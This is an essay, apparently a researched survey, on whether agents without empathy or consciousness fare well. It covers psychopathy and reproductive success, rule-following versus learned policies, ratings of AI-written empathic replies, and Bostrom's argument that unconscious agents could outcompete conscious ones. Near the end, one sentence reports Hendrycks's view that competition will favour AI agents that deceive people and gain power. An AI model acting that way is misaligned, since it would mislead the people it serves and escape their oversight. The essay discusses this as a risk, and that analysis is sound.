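The affective traits are the most relevant to empathy, and their results are mixed. Ene and colleagues mostly report the direction of these associations, not their size, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. The finding on grandchildren is a reason not to judge fitness by the number of children alone. A woman with four children who each have one child has more children than a woman with three who each have two, but she has four grandchildren rather than six.

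Evidence on mortality is mostly indirect. Students with higher scores had habits and health problems that predicted shorter lives, and women with higher scores reported more miscarriages. Infant deaths were more common in regions where women scored higher, but this doesn't show that the high-scoring women were the ones who lost children.

Most of the harm to health is associated with impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour rather than callousness. Callous and manipulative people also tend to do better than impulsive ones on tests of intelligence and self-control. Someone who felt little for others but planned carefully might therefore avoid much of the damage that psychopaths do to themselves. This weakens any argument that uses the poor outcomes of many psychopaths to show that low empathy must be a disadvantage.

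Psychopathy is more consistently associated with worse parenting than with having more or fewer children. In a nationally representative American sample, parents who scored higher on psychopathy reported treating their children more harshly or neglectfully, even after the researchers accounted for how difficult the children were. Divorced parents who scored higher were less likely to offer financial support for children living with the other parent, whether or not they had a job. The effect on fitness is less certain, because the other parent or the wider family may make up for the neglect. Ene and colleagues found no considerable evidence that psychopathic parents put their children's lives at risk.

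Međedović and Hromatko (2025), in *Adaptiveness of dark personalities*, surveyed 690 Croatians aged 21 to 66. The simple correlation between psychopathy and number of children was −0.01, which is practically zero. Only after they adjusted for age, sex, education, income and other personality traits was each extra point on a five-point psychopathy scale associated with more children, by about 19%. Each extra point of sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering, was associated with about 16% fewer.

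Some adjustment is necessary because many of the younger people will have more children later. But the 19% applies to people who are more psychopathic than others without being more sadistic, and the two traits often occur together, with a correlation of 0.55 in this sample. Sadism may therefore cancel out whatever psychopathy adds. Međedović and Hromatko also expected psychopathy to bring a larger advantage to men and to people in cities, where exploiters might find new victims more easily, but they found neither difference.

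### Income and power

Most people who care less than average about others are not psychopaths, so studies of ordinary selfishness are also useful. *Generosity pays* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2018) analysed four large surveys of Americans and Europeans. It measured unselfishness by both attitudes, such as how important people thought it was to help others, and behaviour, such as giving money or time (Stockholm University, *New study shows unselfish people have more children and earn more money*). The most unselfish people had the most children.

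The results for income were more mixed. According to Pacific Standard's *Altruists Make More Money and Have More Kids*, British people who gave and volunteered more in 2010 had larger increases in income and number of children by 2016. In an American survey that covered 14 years, the most generous quarter had the highest incomes, but in the other two surveys, moderately generous people earned the most. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the most generous may accept lower pay for work that helps others.

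Measuring generosity first makes it less likely that a higher income caused it, though someone who expects a promotion may already be giving more. A secure job or a close circle of friends could also make a person both more generous and readier to have children. Eriksson and colleagues think better relationships may explain the pattern, but PsyPost's *Study finds selfish people have fewer children and earn less money* quotes Eriksson as saying that they cannot test this with their data.

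Selfish people might still win contests for power, where one person's gain is more often another's loss. *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) followed two groups of American graduates, with 457 and 214 people, for about 14 years. All had taken personality tests as students. Disagreeableness had almost no association with later power, with standardised effects of 0.05 and 0.02, where 0 means no association. Extraversion, which includes being sociable and assertive, had effects of 0.25 and 0.24.

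In the smaller group, colleagues also rated how each person behaved at work. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which was associated with having less power. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and disagreeable people reached powerful positions about as often as agreeable ones. Disagreeableness was no more useful in organisations with an aggressive culture, where one might expect it to help.

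This may seem to conflict with reports that psychopaths are common in business. In one study of 203 corporate professionals, 3.9% reached the checklist's threshold, several times the rate in the general population but only eight people. Sanz-García and colleagues calculated a rate of 12.9% in organisations from three studies with 668 people in total. Even if these rates are right, psychopathic people may choose business careers more often without rising faster in them. Power can also make people more disagreeable, which is why Anderson and colleagues measured personality before their subjects' careers began.

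### Success among people who cooperate

How well exploiters do depends on how other people respond to them. Many of the men in these studies were in prison, where they had fewer chances to have children and faced risks to their health. The results reflect how psychopaths fare in societies with police and courts. In a society that rarely caught exploiters, the same traits might raise fitness.

Small societies can punish exploiters without police. Hunter-gatherers who don't store food typically live in camps of 30–40 people and share meat, because no hunter succeeds every day. They reject anyone who tries to dominate and may cast out those who don't cooperate. Among the BaYaka of Congo, people with larger social networks have more children. Ene and colleagues therefore predict that psychopathic traits would lower fitness in such groups, where a bad reputation is hard to escape. When they wrote,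 nobody had measured psychopathy in a small-scale society. Most of the evidence comes from rich, industrial countries, so it may not show how low empathy affected fitness during most of human evolution.

Even a successful psychopath depends on people with more empathy than he has. Someone fed and comforted him as a baby, nurses look after him when he is ill, and his children may survive because their other parent stays. These studies measure how a few people with little empathy do among many who have more, so we can't infer from them how a population would do if nobody had any. The difference could be large. In the hawk-dove game, a lone hawk among doves gets 2 from every contest, but in a population of hawks the average is −9.

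## Agents that follow rules without feeling

Agents without empathy might still treat each other well by following rules. They would avoid the distress that others' suffering causes, but they would need another way to notice who needs help and decide what to do.

### Rules, learned policies and the absence of experience

An agent that feels nothing can still be flexible, though people often picture it as a machine that works through a list of instructions. It can act on a learned policy, a way of choosing what to do that it has picked up from examples or trial and error. An agent that uses fixed rules can also have experiences.

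| | Applies fixed, explicit rules | Acts on a flexible, learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Has experiences | A judge who awards damages because the statute requires it | A nurse who has learned over the years how to calm a frightened child |
| Presumably has none | A program that refunds every customer whose parcel arrives late | A program that has learned Go by playing millions of games against itself |

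The Go program has to obey the rules of the game, but it has no list of rules for choosing good moves. Training adjusted the numbers inside it until it tended to win, and it can respond sensibly to positions that nobody has seen before. If fixed rules are too clumsy for a complicated world, that is a problem for the refund program but not for every agent that lacks feeling.

Learned policies can be rigid too. A driver on her way to the shops may turn off towards her office out of habit, even though she is fully conscious and nobody gave her a rule.

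### Acting on principle

If principles can replace empathy, some people should have little empathy and still behave well. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett thought that some autistic people were an example. *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002) examines the common view that psychopaths are amoral because they lack empathy. Researchers said that autistic people lacked it too, yet many autistic people care a great deal about doing the right thing, so Kennett concluded that a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths amoral. She thought that autistic people work out what they ought to do and do it because it is right, out of a "reverence for reason" that psychopaths lack. This fits Immanuel Kant's view that morality rests on reason better than David Hume's view that it rests on sympathy.

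One of her examples is Temple Grandin, who is autistic and finds other people's emotions bewildering. Grandin built up memories of how people behaved and replayed them like videotapes until she could predict what someone would do. Another is Jim Sinclair, also autistic, who once met a person sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that doing something would be better than nothing, but had to work out that the person needed to be touched.

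Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, objects that psychopaths and autistic people lack different kinds of empathy. Psychopaths can usually work out what others feel but are hardly moved by it. Autistic people find it harder to work out, but often respond emotionally once they know. Sinclair called this "not understanding rather than not caring". In an experiment Bollard cites, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely to notice, but those who noticed reacted and offered comfort as often as other children. Affective empathy could therefore explain why autistic people care about others and psychopaths don't.

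Bollard also doubts that the examples show people acting on principle. Sinclair may have wanted to do the right thing, may have wanted to do what people normally do when someone cries, or may have been moved by the tears.

Later research hasn't settled the matter. According to *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress*, studies consistently find lower cognitive empathy in autistic people, but some find less emotional empathy than in other people and others find as much or more. In *Empathy and Autism*, autistic people reported less emotional empathy for both pleasant and unpleasant emotions, which favours Kennett, though the study relied on self-reports. Some of the difficulty may also come from a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people. *The social self* describes an experiment in which autistic people passed information to each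 other about as well as non-autistic people did, while mixed pairs did worse.

Kennett's argument depends on there being people who feel little for others but behave well on principle, and it isn't clear that autistic people fit that description. Her examples support the narrower claim that careful reasoning can partly substitute for cognitive empathy. They don't show whether an agent without any conscious experience would behave well, because Grandin and Sinclair are both conscious.

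### Obeying a rule that helps nobody

People with ordinary empathy also follow many rules for reasons unrelated to it. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tested this in experiments with about 14,000 people, most of them American online workers. In the main task, each person moved a circle across a screen past a traffic light that stayed red for 12 seconds. They began with 20 units of money, worth a dollar in total, and lost one unit every second. The researchers told them that they would earn most by moving as fast as possible, but that the rule was to wait for green.

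Participants were anonymous and alone, and breaking the rule carried no penalty and hurt no one. Even so, 55–70% waited, giving up about half of what they could have earned.

People follow rules partly because they care what others do and think. When Gächter and colleagues asked people to decide whether they would obey a rule to wait in different circumstances, about 28% chose to wait if hardly anyone else did, and 56% if nearly everyone did. But about 23% chose to wait regardless of what others did or approved of. Gächter and colleagues take this as evidence that some people respect rules for their own sake.

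In another version, breaking the rule cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, which raised the share of people who waited from 55% to 61%. Adding a 10% chance of losing all their money made almost no difference, but a 90% chance raised the share to 78%. Concern for others therefore added little to the effect of the rule alone. However, a dollar for a large charity is a weak test of empathy, since no particular person suffers if it isn't paid.

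The experiments show that people will follow a rule to their own disadvantage when there is nobody to empathise with. They do not show that these people obeyed without feeling. Those who waited were more prone to shame, and someone may wait at a pointless red light because jumping it feels wrong.

The results also suggest that people can become less likely to follow a rule after seeing others break it. Among people who repeated the task without watching anyone else, 77% waited. Seeing one rule-breaker in a group lowered that by about eight percentage points, and after watching six people go through the red light, 55% waited.

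### Cooperating without checking the cost

A person who follows a principle can also benefit from it, if others can see that she isn't calculating what she would gain by breaking it. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) studies this with a model called the envelope game. In each round, a player receives a sealed envelope that states how much she would gain by cheating her partner. She can open it or leave it closed, and then she cooperates or cheats. Her partner sees both choices and decides whether to keep playing with her.

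Suppose she gets a payoff of 1 in every round in which she cooperates, and each round has an 80% chance of leading to another if her partner stays. The relationship is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 to her on average. Cheating would bring her 2 in nine out of ten rounds and 10 in the other one.

If she opens the envelopes, she will eventually find a 10. Cheating is then worth more than the whole relationship, so her partner can't rely on her. Now suppose that her partner leaves if she ever looks. If she cheats without knowing what is in the envelope, she gets 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 on average and loses the relationship. Since 2.8 is less than 5, she does better to leave every envelope closed and cooperate. In general, cooperation can last if

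- the relationship is worth more than the **largest** temptation, when she looks
- the relationship is worth more than the **average** temptation, when she doesn't.

Not looking at the temptation before cooperating therefore matters when large temptations are rare and cheating harms the partner enough that he is better off leaving. If he gains 1 when the other player cooperates and loses 10 when she cheats, a player who cheats one time in ten gives him an average of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 per round, so he should leave. If being cheated cost him only 2, he would gain an average of 0.7 per round and could tolerate the cheating.

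Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread. These populations often settled on cooperation without looking, but they also often settled on a bad outcome in which one side always cheats and the other always leaves. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues tested the idea with people in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). Participants were more likely to cooperate without checking the cost when others could see how they decided.

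The model applies equally to principle and to love. A politician with firm convictions and a husband who never considers leaving are both trustworthy because neither weighs up each new temptation. A rule can therefore serve the purpose that Frank assigned to emotions such as guilt, and an agent that felt nothing could earn the same trust by following a rule never to weigh up temptations.

The agent would still have to convince others that it agreed to help without first checking what helping would involve. People reveal that they are checking when they hesitate, or when they ask how long a paper is before agreeing to proofread it. A computer program could check in a fraction of a second, so its partners wouldn't see it hesitate and would need other evidence, such as a way of inspecting how it makes decisions.

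### Where rules fail

Someone who never considers what they could lose will sometimes lose far too much. Fixed rules have a similar weakness, because the people who write them can't foresee every situation. A driver who waits at a red light at an empty junction while her passenger bleeds is following a good rule in a case it wasn't meant for.

An agent also has to recognise when a rule applies. Bollard quotes the philosopher Barbara Herman, who argues that moral principle alone can't make anyone sensitive to need. When the neurologist Oliver Sacks arrived at Grandin's after a long journey, she didn't notice that he was tired and thirsty, so she didn't offer him a drink. A rule to offer thirsty guests a drink would not have helped her, but a cruder rule to offer every guest a drink would have. Bollard thinks affective empathy is an important way of noticing such things. But a program could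 learn to recognise a tired face without being moved by it.

People can also exploit a rule. A customer of the company that refunds late parcels could give a slightly wrong address, wait for the delay and collect the refund. Judging each case on its merits would stop him, but it would help cheats who invent excuses.

*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) models this trade-off. In the model, people first decide whether to contribute to a shared project, and others then decide whether to trust them. Contributing normally does more good than harm, but not when the contributor is ill or in some other difficulty. Under a flexible norm, people still trust someone who didn't contribute but seems to have had a good excuse, while under a rigid norm they trust only those who contributed.

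Lie-Panis and colleagues use illustrative numbers in which a contribution gives others 0.75 and takes 0.5 from the contributor in normal times but 2 in hardship, which happens a fifth of the time. If everyone contributed only in normal times, the average gain per person would be 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If everyone contributed in hardship too, the average would fall to 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.25 = −0.05, so the project would do more harm than good.

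Under the rigid norm, people can't use excuses to avoid contributing. If others believe 40% of false excuses, people under the flexible norm contribute in normal times only if they value a future reward at least 42% as much as an immediate one. Under the rigid norm, 25% is enough, so less patient people contribute as well. Lie-Panis and colleagues therefore expect flexible norms among family and friends, and rigid ones among strangers, who can't easily check each other's excuses.

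Like the flexible norm, empathy can be exploited, because people can pretend to be in distress. An agent that ignored all excuses would be harder to exploit, but it would do worse than an empathetic one wherever most excuses were true. It would also follow bad rules as faithfully as good ones, and Gächter and colleagues point out that people have committed atrocities by obeying.

A learned policy can avoid some of these failures by responding to details that the rules don't cover. It can still fail in situations unlike those it learned from, and people can search for inputs that mislead it.

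### What current AI systems can do

AI systems are the most capable agents that may feel nothing. By late 2026, the best can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

These systems learn their behaviour through training rather than following a list of rules. A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good behaviour. Some developers also write down principles, have the model criticise and rewrite its own replies using them, and train it on the results. The principles influence what the model learns, but it can still depart from them.

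Researchers disagree about whether any of these systems is conscious. In 2025 the philosopher Patrick Butlin and colleagues proposed checking AI systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as making information available throughout the system. The more of these features a system has, the stronger a candidate for consciousness it is. They assume that the right kind of computation could be enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in the same year that computation probably isn't enough, and that consciousness may depend on being alive. On his view, AI is unlikely to become conscious just by becoming more intelligent.

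If Seth is right, AI systems already show that an agent can do difficult intellectual work without feeling anything. But as with Claudia, this wouldn't mean that a species without feeling could have developed the same abilities, because AI systems learned them from text written by people who feel.

### Replies that people find compassionate

AI systems can also write what an empathetic person would write. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reviews eight studies that measured empathy, and in all but one, AI replies seemed at least as empathetic as doctors' replies. In the best-known study, from 2023, clinicians rated answers to patients' questions on an online forum without knowing who had written them. They rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. The doctors' answers were much shorter, which may be one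 reason they were rated lower.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared replies from a version of GPT-4 and from trained crisis-line volunteers to the same ten descriptions of good and bad experiences. Readers who didn't know the source preferred the AI's reply 74% of the time. When labels identified the source, the figure fell to 62%, and the AI's lead in compassion ratings fell from 0.83 to 0.38 points on a five-point scale. However, the readers were judging replies to other people's experiences, and the volunteers normally help callers by talking to them.

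The fall could be partly due to people looking more closely at the replies, so a better test keeps the words the same. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe an experiment in which AI wrote every reply and the researchers randomly labelled some as human. People found the replies more empathetic when they believed a person had written them. But in the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people preferred AI's relationship advice to human advice whatever the label said.

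In three experiments, Wenger and colleagues also let participants choose whether a human or an AI would respond to situations they imagined themselves in. Participants chose the human 57–62% of the time, but rated the AI's replies higher when they chose it. The size of the AI's lead depended a good deal on who wrote the human replies. It was more than 0.8 of a point on a seven-point scale when student research assistants wrote them, but about 0.2 when the writers were crisis responders and people selected for writing empathetic replies.

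These ratings are good evidence that an AI system can work out what a distressed person would like to hear and put it into words. That is a large part of cognitive empathy, although *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) suggests that the replies tend to follow a template. But if a label can change how people rate identical words, the ratings don't measure what the writer felt. Wenger and colleagues assume that AI feels nothing, but their experiments would have produced the same results if it had feelings.

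Kind words are also an easy form of help. The squirrel that adopted an orphan put her own young at risk, and a friend who sits up all night with someone loses sleep. These experiments didn't require the AI to give anything up, so they show that it can express empathic concern, but not that it would help if helping required a sacrifice.

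## The argument that unconscious agents would displace conscious ones

An agent that felt nothing could threaten agents that feel by doing the same work for less, even if it treated everyone decently. The best-known version of this worry comes from Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*. Bostrom argues that we can't trust evolution to keep producing better forms of life just because it has already led from microbes to minds. Even a reliable trend can stop, and the past success may have been luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of planets, anyone able to think about it would still live on one of the others.

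### The outsourcers and the workers

His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Technology makes it possible to copy minds and divide them into parts.
2. Competition continues, and no central authority limits it.
3. The most productive arrangements of those parts may not be conscious.
4. Less productive agents lose ground to more productive ones.
5. Conscious agents may therefore dwindle or disappear, even while wealth and intelligence grow.

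Bostrom illustrates this with two scenarios. In the first, people learn to "upload" themselves by scanning a brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. Uploads make many copies of themselves. Later, engineers work out how to separate a mind's faculties into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload that needs its accounts done rents an arithmetic module. Then it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to make its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, and they gradually lose out to those that outsource it.

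The result might resemble a company. We usually assume that a company feels nothing beyond what its staff feel, so if the staff are modules too simple to feel anything, the whole economy could run without conscious experience. Bostrom later called such a society "a Disneyland with no children". The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discusses this line in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014).

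In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose nearly everything they valued. People enjoy humour, love, games, art and friendship because a taste for them once helped our ancestors. If non-stop repetitive work becomes the best way to multiply, agents with those tastes will fall behind agents without them. Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep both their consciousness and the activities they value for their own sake.

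He expects competition to be much harsher among uploads than among people. Most people today don't try to have as many children as possible, and children take years to grow up, so the economy has been able to grow faster than the population. An upload could produce an adult copy of itself almost instantly. If uploads doubled in number every day, one would become more than a million in 20 days. No economy could grow that fast, and average income would fall until most uploads could barely afford to run.

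Bostrom describes these scenarios only to undermine confidence that competition leads somewhere good. He says we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that it leads to such scenarios by default. Someone who gave each of the first four steps an even chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would put the probability of the outcome at 1 in 16. That is a low probability, but it would be a high risk of losing everything of value.

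### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom points out that conscious agents could be outcompeted in two ways. They could run out of resources and die out, or they could survive as a shrinking share of a growing total.

Suppose eudaemonic agents and their rivals each begin with 100 units of wealth. With no limit on total wealth, the eudaemonic agents' wealth grows by 2% a year and their rivals' by 5%, so the eudaemonic agents keep getting richer while their share of the total falls towards zero. If the total can't rise above 200 units, their share falls in the same way, but they get poorer.

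| | At the start | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eudaemonic agents' share | 50% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Their wealth if the total can grow | 100 | 724 | 5,248 |
| Their wealth if the total stays at 200 | 100 | 10 | 0.6 |

If each agent needs one unit to live, the last eudaemonic agent in the fixed economy dies during the second century.

Bostrom thinks the growing economy would be a disaster too, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. The harm depends on where the rivals' wealth comes from. He accepts that robots without feelings could leave eudaemonic agents better off by producing wealth that would not otherwise exist. The loss is clearest with finite resources that nobody owns yet, such as distant stars. Bostrom also doubts that a tiny minority could protect its property indefinitely from much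 richer neighbours.

### Whether display would preserve consciousness

People write poetry and throw parties, and peacocks grow enormous tails, partly to advertise qualities that others can't easily see. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that agents in the far future would still need such displays and that only conscious agents could produce them.

Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads that copy themselves don't need mates. This removes only part of the need for displays, since people also use them to win allies and deter rivals.

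His point about auditing is more serious. Lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches. In future, an auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify that it was honest or skilled. The certificate would still be hard for a fraud to get, but an honest agent could get it with far less effort than a display would take. In Bidner and Francois's model, too, consciousness loses its use once agents can see who will cooperate.

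Costly displays could also survive even if they were worthless in themselves. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth. Bostrom says future displays might be more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song.

Another difficulty is that a display can preserve consciousness only if unconscious agents can't imitate it. The problem has grown since he wrote, because AI systems now write poems and jokes, whether or not they feel anything.

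### Whether minds would be copied and stripped down

Uploading may be a long way off. In *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), Alexander discusses the economist Robin Hanson's book about an economy of uploads, which Hanson calls ems. Alexander points out that engineers usually build a technology before they understand the biological version. Cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings. At the time, attempts to simulate even a nematode worm had mostly failed.

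Bostrom's argument doesn't need uploads, though, as long as some capable agents can multiply by copying. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Alexander points to millions of running copies of the language model GPT. It is less certain that dividing minds into modules would be an advantage. Bostrom concedes that a mathematics module might work well only with a language module built to fit it, and that the most efficient unit might be about as complex as a human mind, but he sees no reason to count on this.

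The writer Kaj Sotala thinks technology will strip minds down by removing the limits that now keep human traits useful. Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* begins with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The fastest copiers took over, and after 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220.

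Sotala argues that people face similar limits. We can't merge our minds, rewrite our desires, hand all our thinking to software or copy our best workers. Once technology lifts those limits, anyone who keeps traits that have become unnecessary will lose to someone who drops them.

The experiment is good evidence that selection discards whatever an environment makes useless. But Spiegelman's RNA only had to copy itself quickly, so almost everything else was useless. The shortened strands could no longer make the protein coat that a virus needs outside the dish. Agents in an economy full of rivals and surprises would have to do much more than copy themselves, and consciousness might help them do it.

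In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply to the review, Hanson makes a similar point. Minds contain the parts they do because those parts once helped our ancestors compete, so he expects competition to repair and reuse most of them. Workers who take breaks get more done. A wandering mind may notice a problem that a focused one misses, and love helps people form useful relationships. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* likewise traces human values to the harsh competition that shaped the rest of life.

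Alexander expects employers to edit ems anyway. They could suppress sexual desire, keep workers permanently on the equivalent of stimulants, and control the reward centres of their brains. He sees almost no interesting difference between an economy of such workers and one of machines, and isn't sure what it would mean for the workers to be conscious.

But none of these changes removes experience. Someone who can think only about drafting contracts has a narrow mental life, perhaps a dreadful one, and belongs in Bostrom's second scenario. Controlling a worker through his reward centres may even require him to feel something. Hanson's reply is therefore fair for early ems, which would be close copies of people. But he offers no assurances about the long term, and a commenter under his post argues that an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power could take over a whole industry,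 so researchers would have a strong incentive to keep looking for parts to remove.

### Whether less productive agents must lose ground

Conscious agents might not have to be as productive as unconscious ones if they could own them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). Parents who hire a security guard out of love for their children don't need the guard to share that love. Similarly, an agent that cared about conscious lives could use unconscious workers and every tactic its rivals use, then spend the proceeds on what it cared about. The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that agents with good values can always copy their rivals' methods in this way.

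Space travel shows how small the disadvantage could be. Suppose two civilisations send out probes that build copies of themselves at each star. One wants only to spread, while the other wants to fill the stars with happy people. The second adds an instruction to its probes to start creating happy lives once there is nowhere left to go. If storing that instruction slows the probes by one part in a trillion, they will be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light years.

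Carlsmith thinks the assumption may still fail. He imagines agents he calls locusts, which value growth for its own sake and would burn a galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something would be reluctant to match them. It also couldn't offer them a deal to stop, because they don't regard the waste as a loss. The sides in an ordinary arms race at least have a reason to make a deal, since both would rather have fewer weapons. Agents with good values might also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie or have to protect frail human bodies.

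Humans could also lose ownership of companies. Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm and its chief executive with a program, and each change raises profits. Eventually, banks run by programs replace the shareholders, the only customers are other automated companies, and the economy keeps growing without benefiting anyone.

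A shareholder gains by replacing her workers with unconscious agents, but she doesn't gain by replacing herself. She would be displaced only if someone robbed her, she left her shares to a program, or other owners reinvested so much more that her shares no longer mattered. Any of these could happen. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, thinks competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power. But the higher productivity of unconscious workers does not by itself imply any of these outcomes.

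The speed of displacement also matters, because people could intervene. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is unconscious. If the ratio of unconscious to conscious agents doubles with each round of copying, unconscious agents pass 1% of the population after seven rounds. If the ratio rises by only 1% per round, it takes 464 rounds. People who are less worried about displacement expect the first uploads to be conscious and later edits to bring small gains, which would leave time to notice the problem and act. That is reassuring if each round takes years, but 464 rounds would last about 15 months if each took a day.

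A series of small changes is also hard to refuse. A mind might happily give up a millionth of what it cared about to have twice as much of the rest. If it kept accepting such offers, it could lose almost everything it had originally valued, even though it had a vast amount of what was left.

### Whether efficient designs would lack experience

The weakest premise is that the most productive designs would feel nothing. Bostrom gives no evidence for it and claims only that we can't rule it out. He says human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, and different materials may favour designs quite unlike us. But minds with those designs could still feel something.

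Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, argue that machines could do without what they call experiential awareness. They start from the fact that brains imagine things partly with the circuits they use to perceive them, and that those circuits can trigger reflexes. A small mammal that pictured a hawk might bolt as if the hawk were there, unless its brain kept track of what was real and present. Engineers could build a machine that planned ahead without such reflexes, and it wouldn't need this protection.

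However, they define experiential awareness as the ability to pick out a "here and now", and they take no position on whether it is felt. It also isn't clear that machines could do without this ability. Any agent that plans has to distinguish its actual situation from the ones it is considering. A chess program that confused the current position with one it was considering could choose an illegal move.

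Whether the premise is true depends largely on what consciousness is. Functionalists think that a system is conscious if it processes information in the right way, whatever it is made of. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter believes that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, which would make the premise false. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett similarly argues that on various physicalist views we should expect AIs to be conscious even if they don't share our preferences.

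Functionalism alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose consciousness means making information available throughout a system. A module that returns an answer only to whoever paid for it might not do that, and a network of such modules might function without sharing information that widely. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether every intelligent agent that models itself and the world would be conscious.

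Integrated information theory instead identifies consciousness with how the parts of a physical system affect one another. It measures consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi), which is high when the system as a whole does more than its parts would separately. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains that two systems can therefore behave identically even though only one is conscious. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) adds that, on this theory, a system in which signals travel only forwards can't be conscious.

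Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, apply the theory to a computer that simulates a human brain down to its synapses. They argue that the simulation would not be conscious, just as a simulated star doesn't bend space around the computer. They suspect that the computer itself, though a real physical system, would count as many tiny separate units, each with very low Φ. If so, people would stop being conscious when they uploaded their minds, before they had outsourced anything. Competition would then favour unconscious agents simply because they could copy themselves.

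The theory does, however, allow non-living things to be conscious. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very like a natural one would be conscious as we are. If brain-like chips were the most efficient hardware, the agents that won out would therefore have experiences. The theory's conclusion that ordinary computers aren't conscious is also disputed. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers has asked why they couldn't be, given that applying the theory means considering every way of dividing up a system and keeping those with the highest Φ.

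If consciousness depends on being alive, as Seth suggests it may, the premise is probably true of any agent that isn't alive. More narrowly, Alexander mentions that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that current AI systems have nothing like them. He says consciousness might be a basic feature of information processing or belong to only a tiny part of it, as Watts imagined in *Blindsight*.

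Consciousness could also be a physical process that is useful for computing. The philosopher David Pearce proposes that each moment of experience is a single quantum state spread across many neurons, and that evolution used such states to solve certain problems with less energy. If so, ordinary computers would feel nothing and might be worse at those problems. Gómez-Emilsson (2017), in *The Universal Plot*, is sympathetic to the idea but admits it looks extremely unlikely, since the brain seems too hot for such states and nobody has found evidence of them.

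| What consciousness depends on | Would the most efficient agents lack it? |
|---|---|
| Sufficient intelligence of any kind (Hutter) | No |
| A particular function, such as sharing information throughout a system | Only if they can do without that function |
| The causal structure of the hardware (Tononi and Koch) | Almost entirely, if they run on ordinary computers; perhaps not, if they run on brain-like chips |
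| Being alive (Seth) | Yes, unless they are living things |
| A physical process that helps with computing (Pearce) | Only if other methods turn out to be better |

Several of these answers depend on engineering as well as philosophy, so we might not know how competition would affect consciousness even if we had a correct theory of it.

### Agents that don't care how anything feels

Gómez-Emilsson works at the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness and especially valence, or how good or bad an experience feels. He contrasts consciousness with pure replicators, which he defines as intelligences that don't care whether their own conscious states, or anyone else's, feel good or bad. A pure replicator puts everything into surviving and making copies of itself. It may feel nothing, or it may be in constant pain.

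He imagines an intelligence choosing between systems that do the same job. Suppose a painful design produces 100 units of output, a pleasant one 98 and an unfeeling one 95. An intelligence that cared about feelings might give up two units and choose the pleasant design. A pure replicator would choose the painful one, and over time it would outcompete the other intelligence. With these numbers, competition would preserve consciousness but spread suffering. If the unfeeling design produced 101 units instead, competition would remove consciousness. If the pleasant design produced 101, pure replicators would create happiness even though they didn't care about it.

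We don't know which order is right. Gómez-Emilsson thinks pleasure and pain will probably each be useful for some tasks, because both have already been useful in evolution. This assumes that the feelings themselves were useful, and not just the brain activity that comes with them. Still, his distinction shows that Bostrom's two scenarios, which end in no experience or in drudgery, leave out a worse outcome that competition could produce if it ignored how agents felt.

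### Changing what competition rewards

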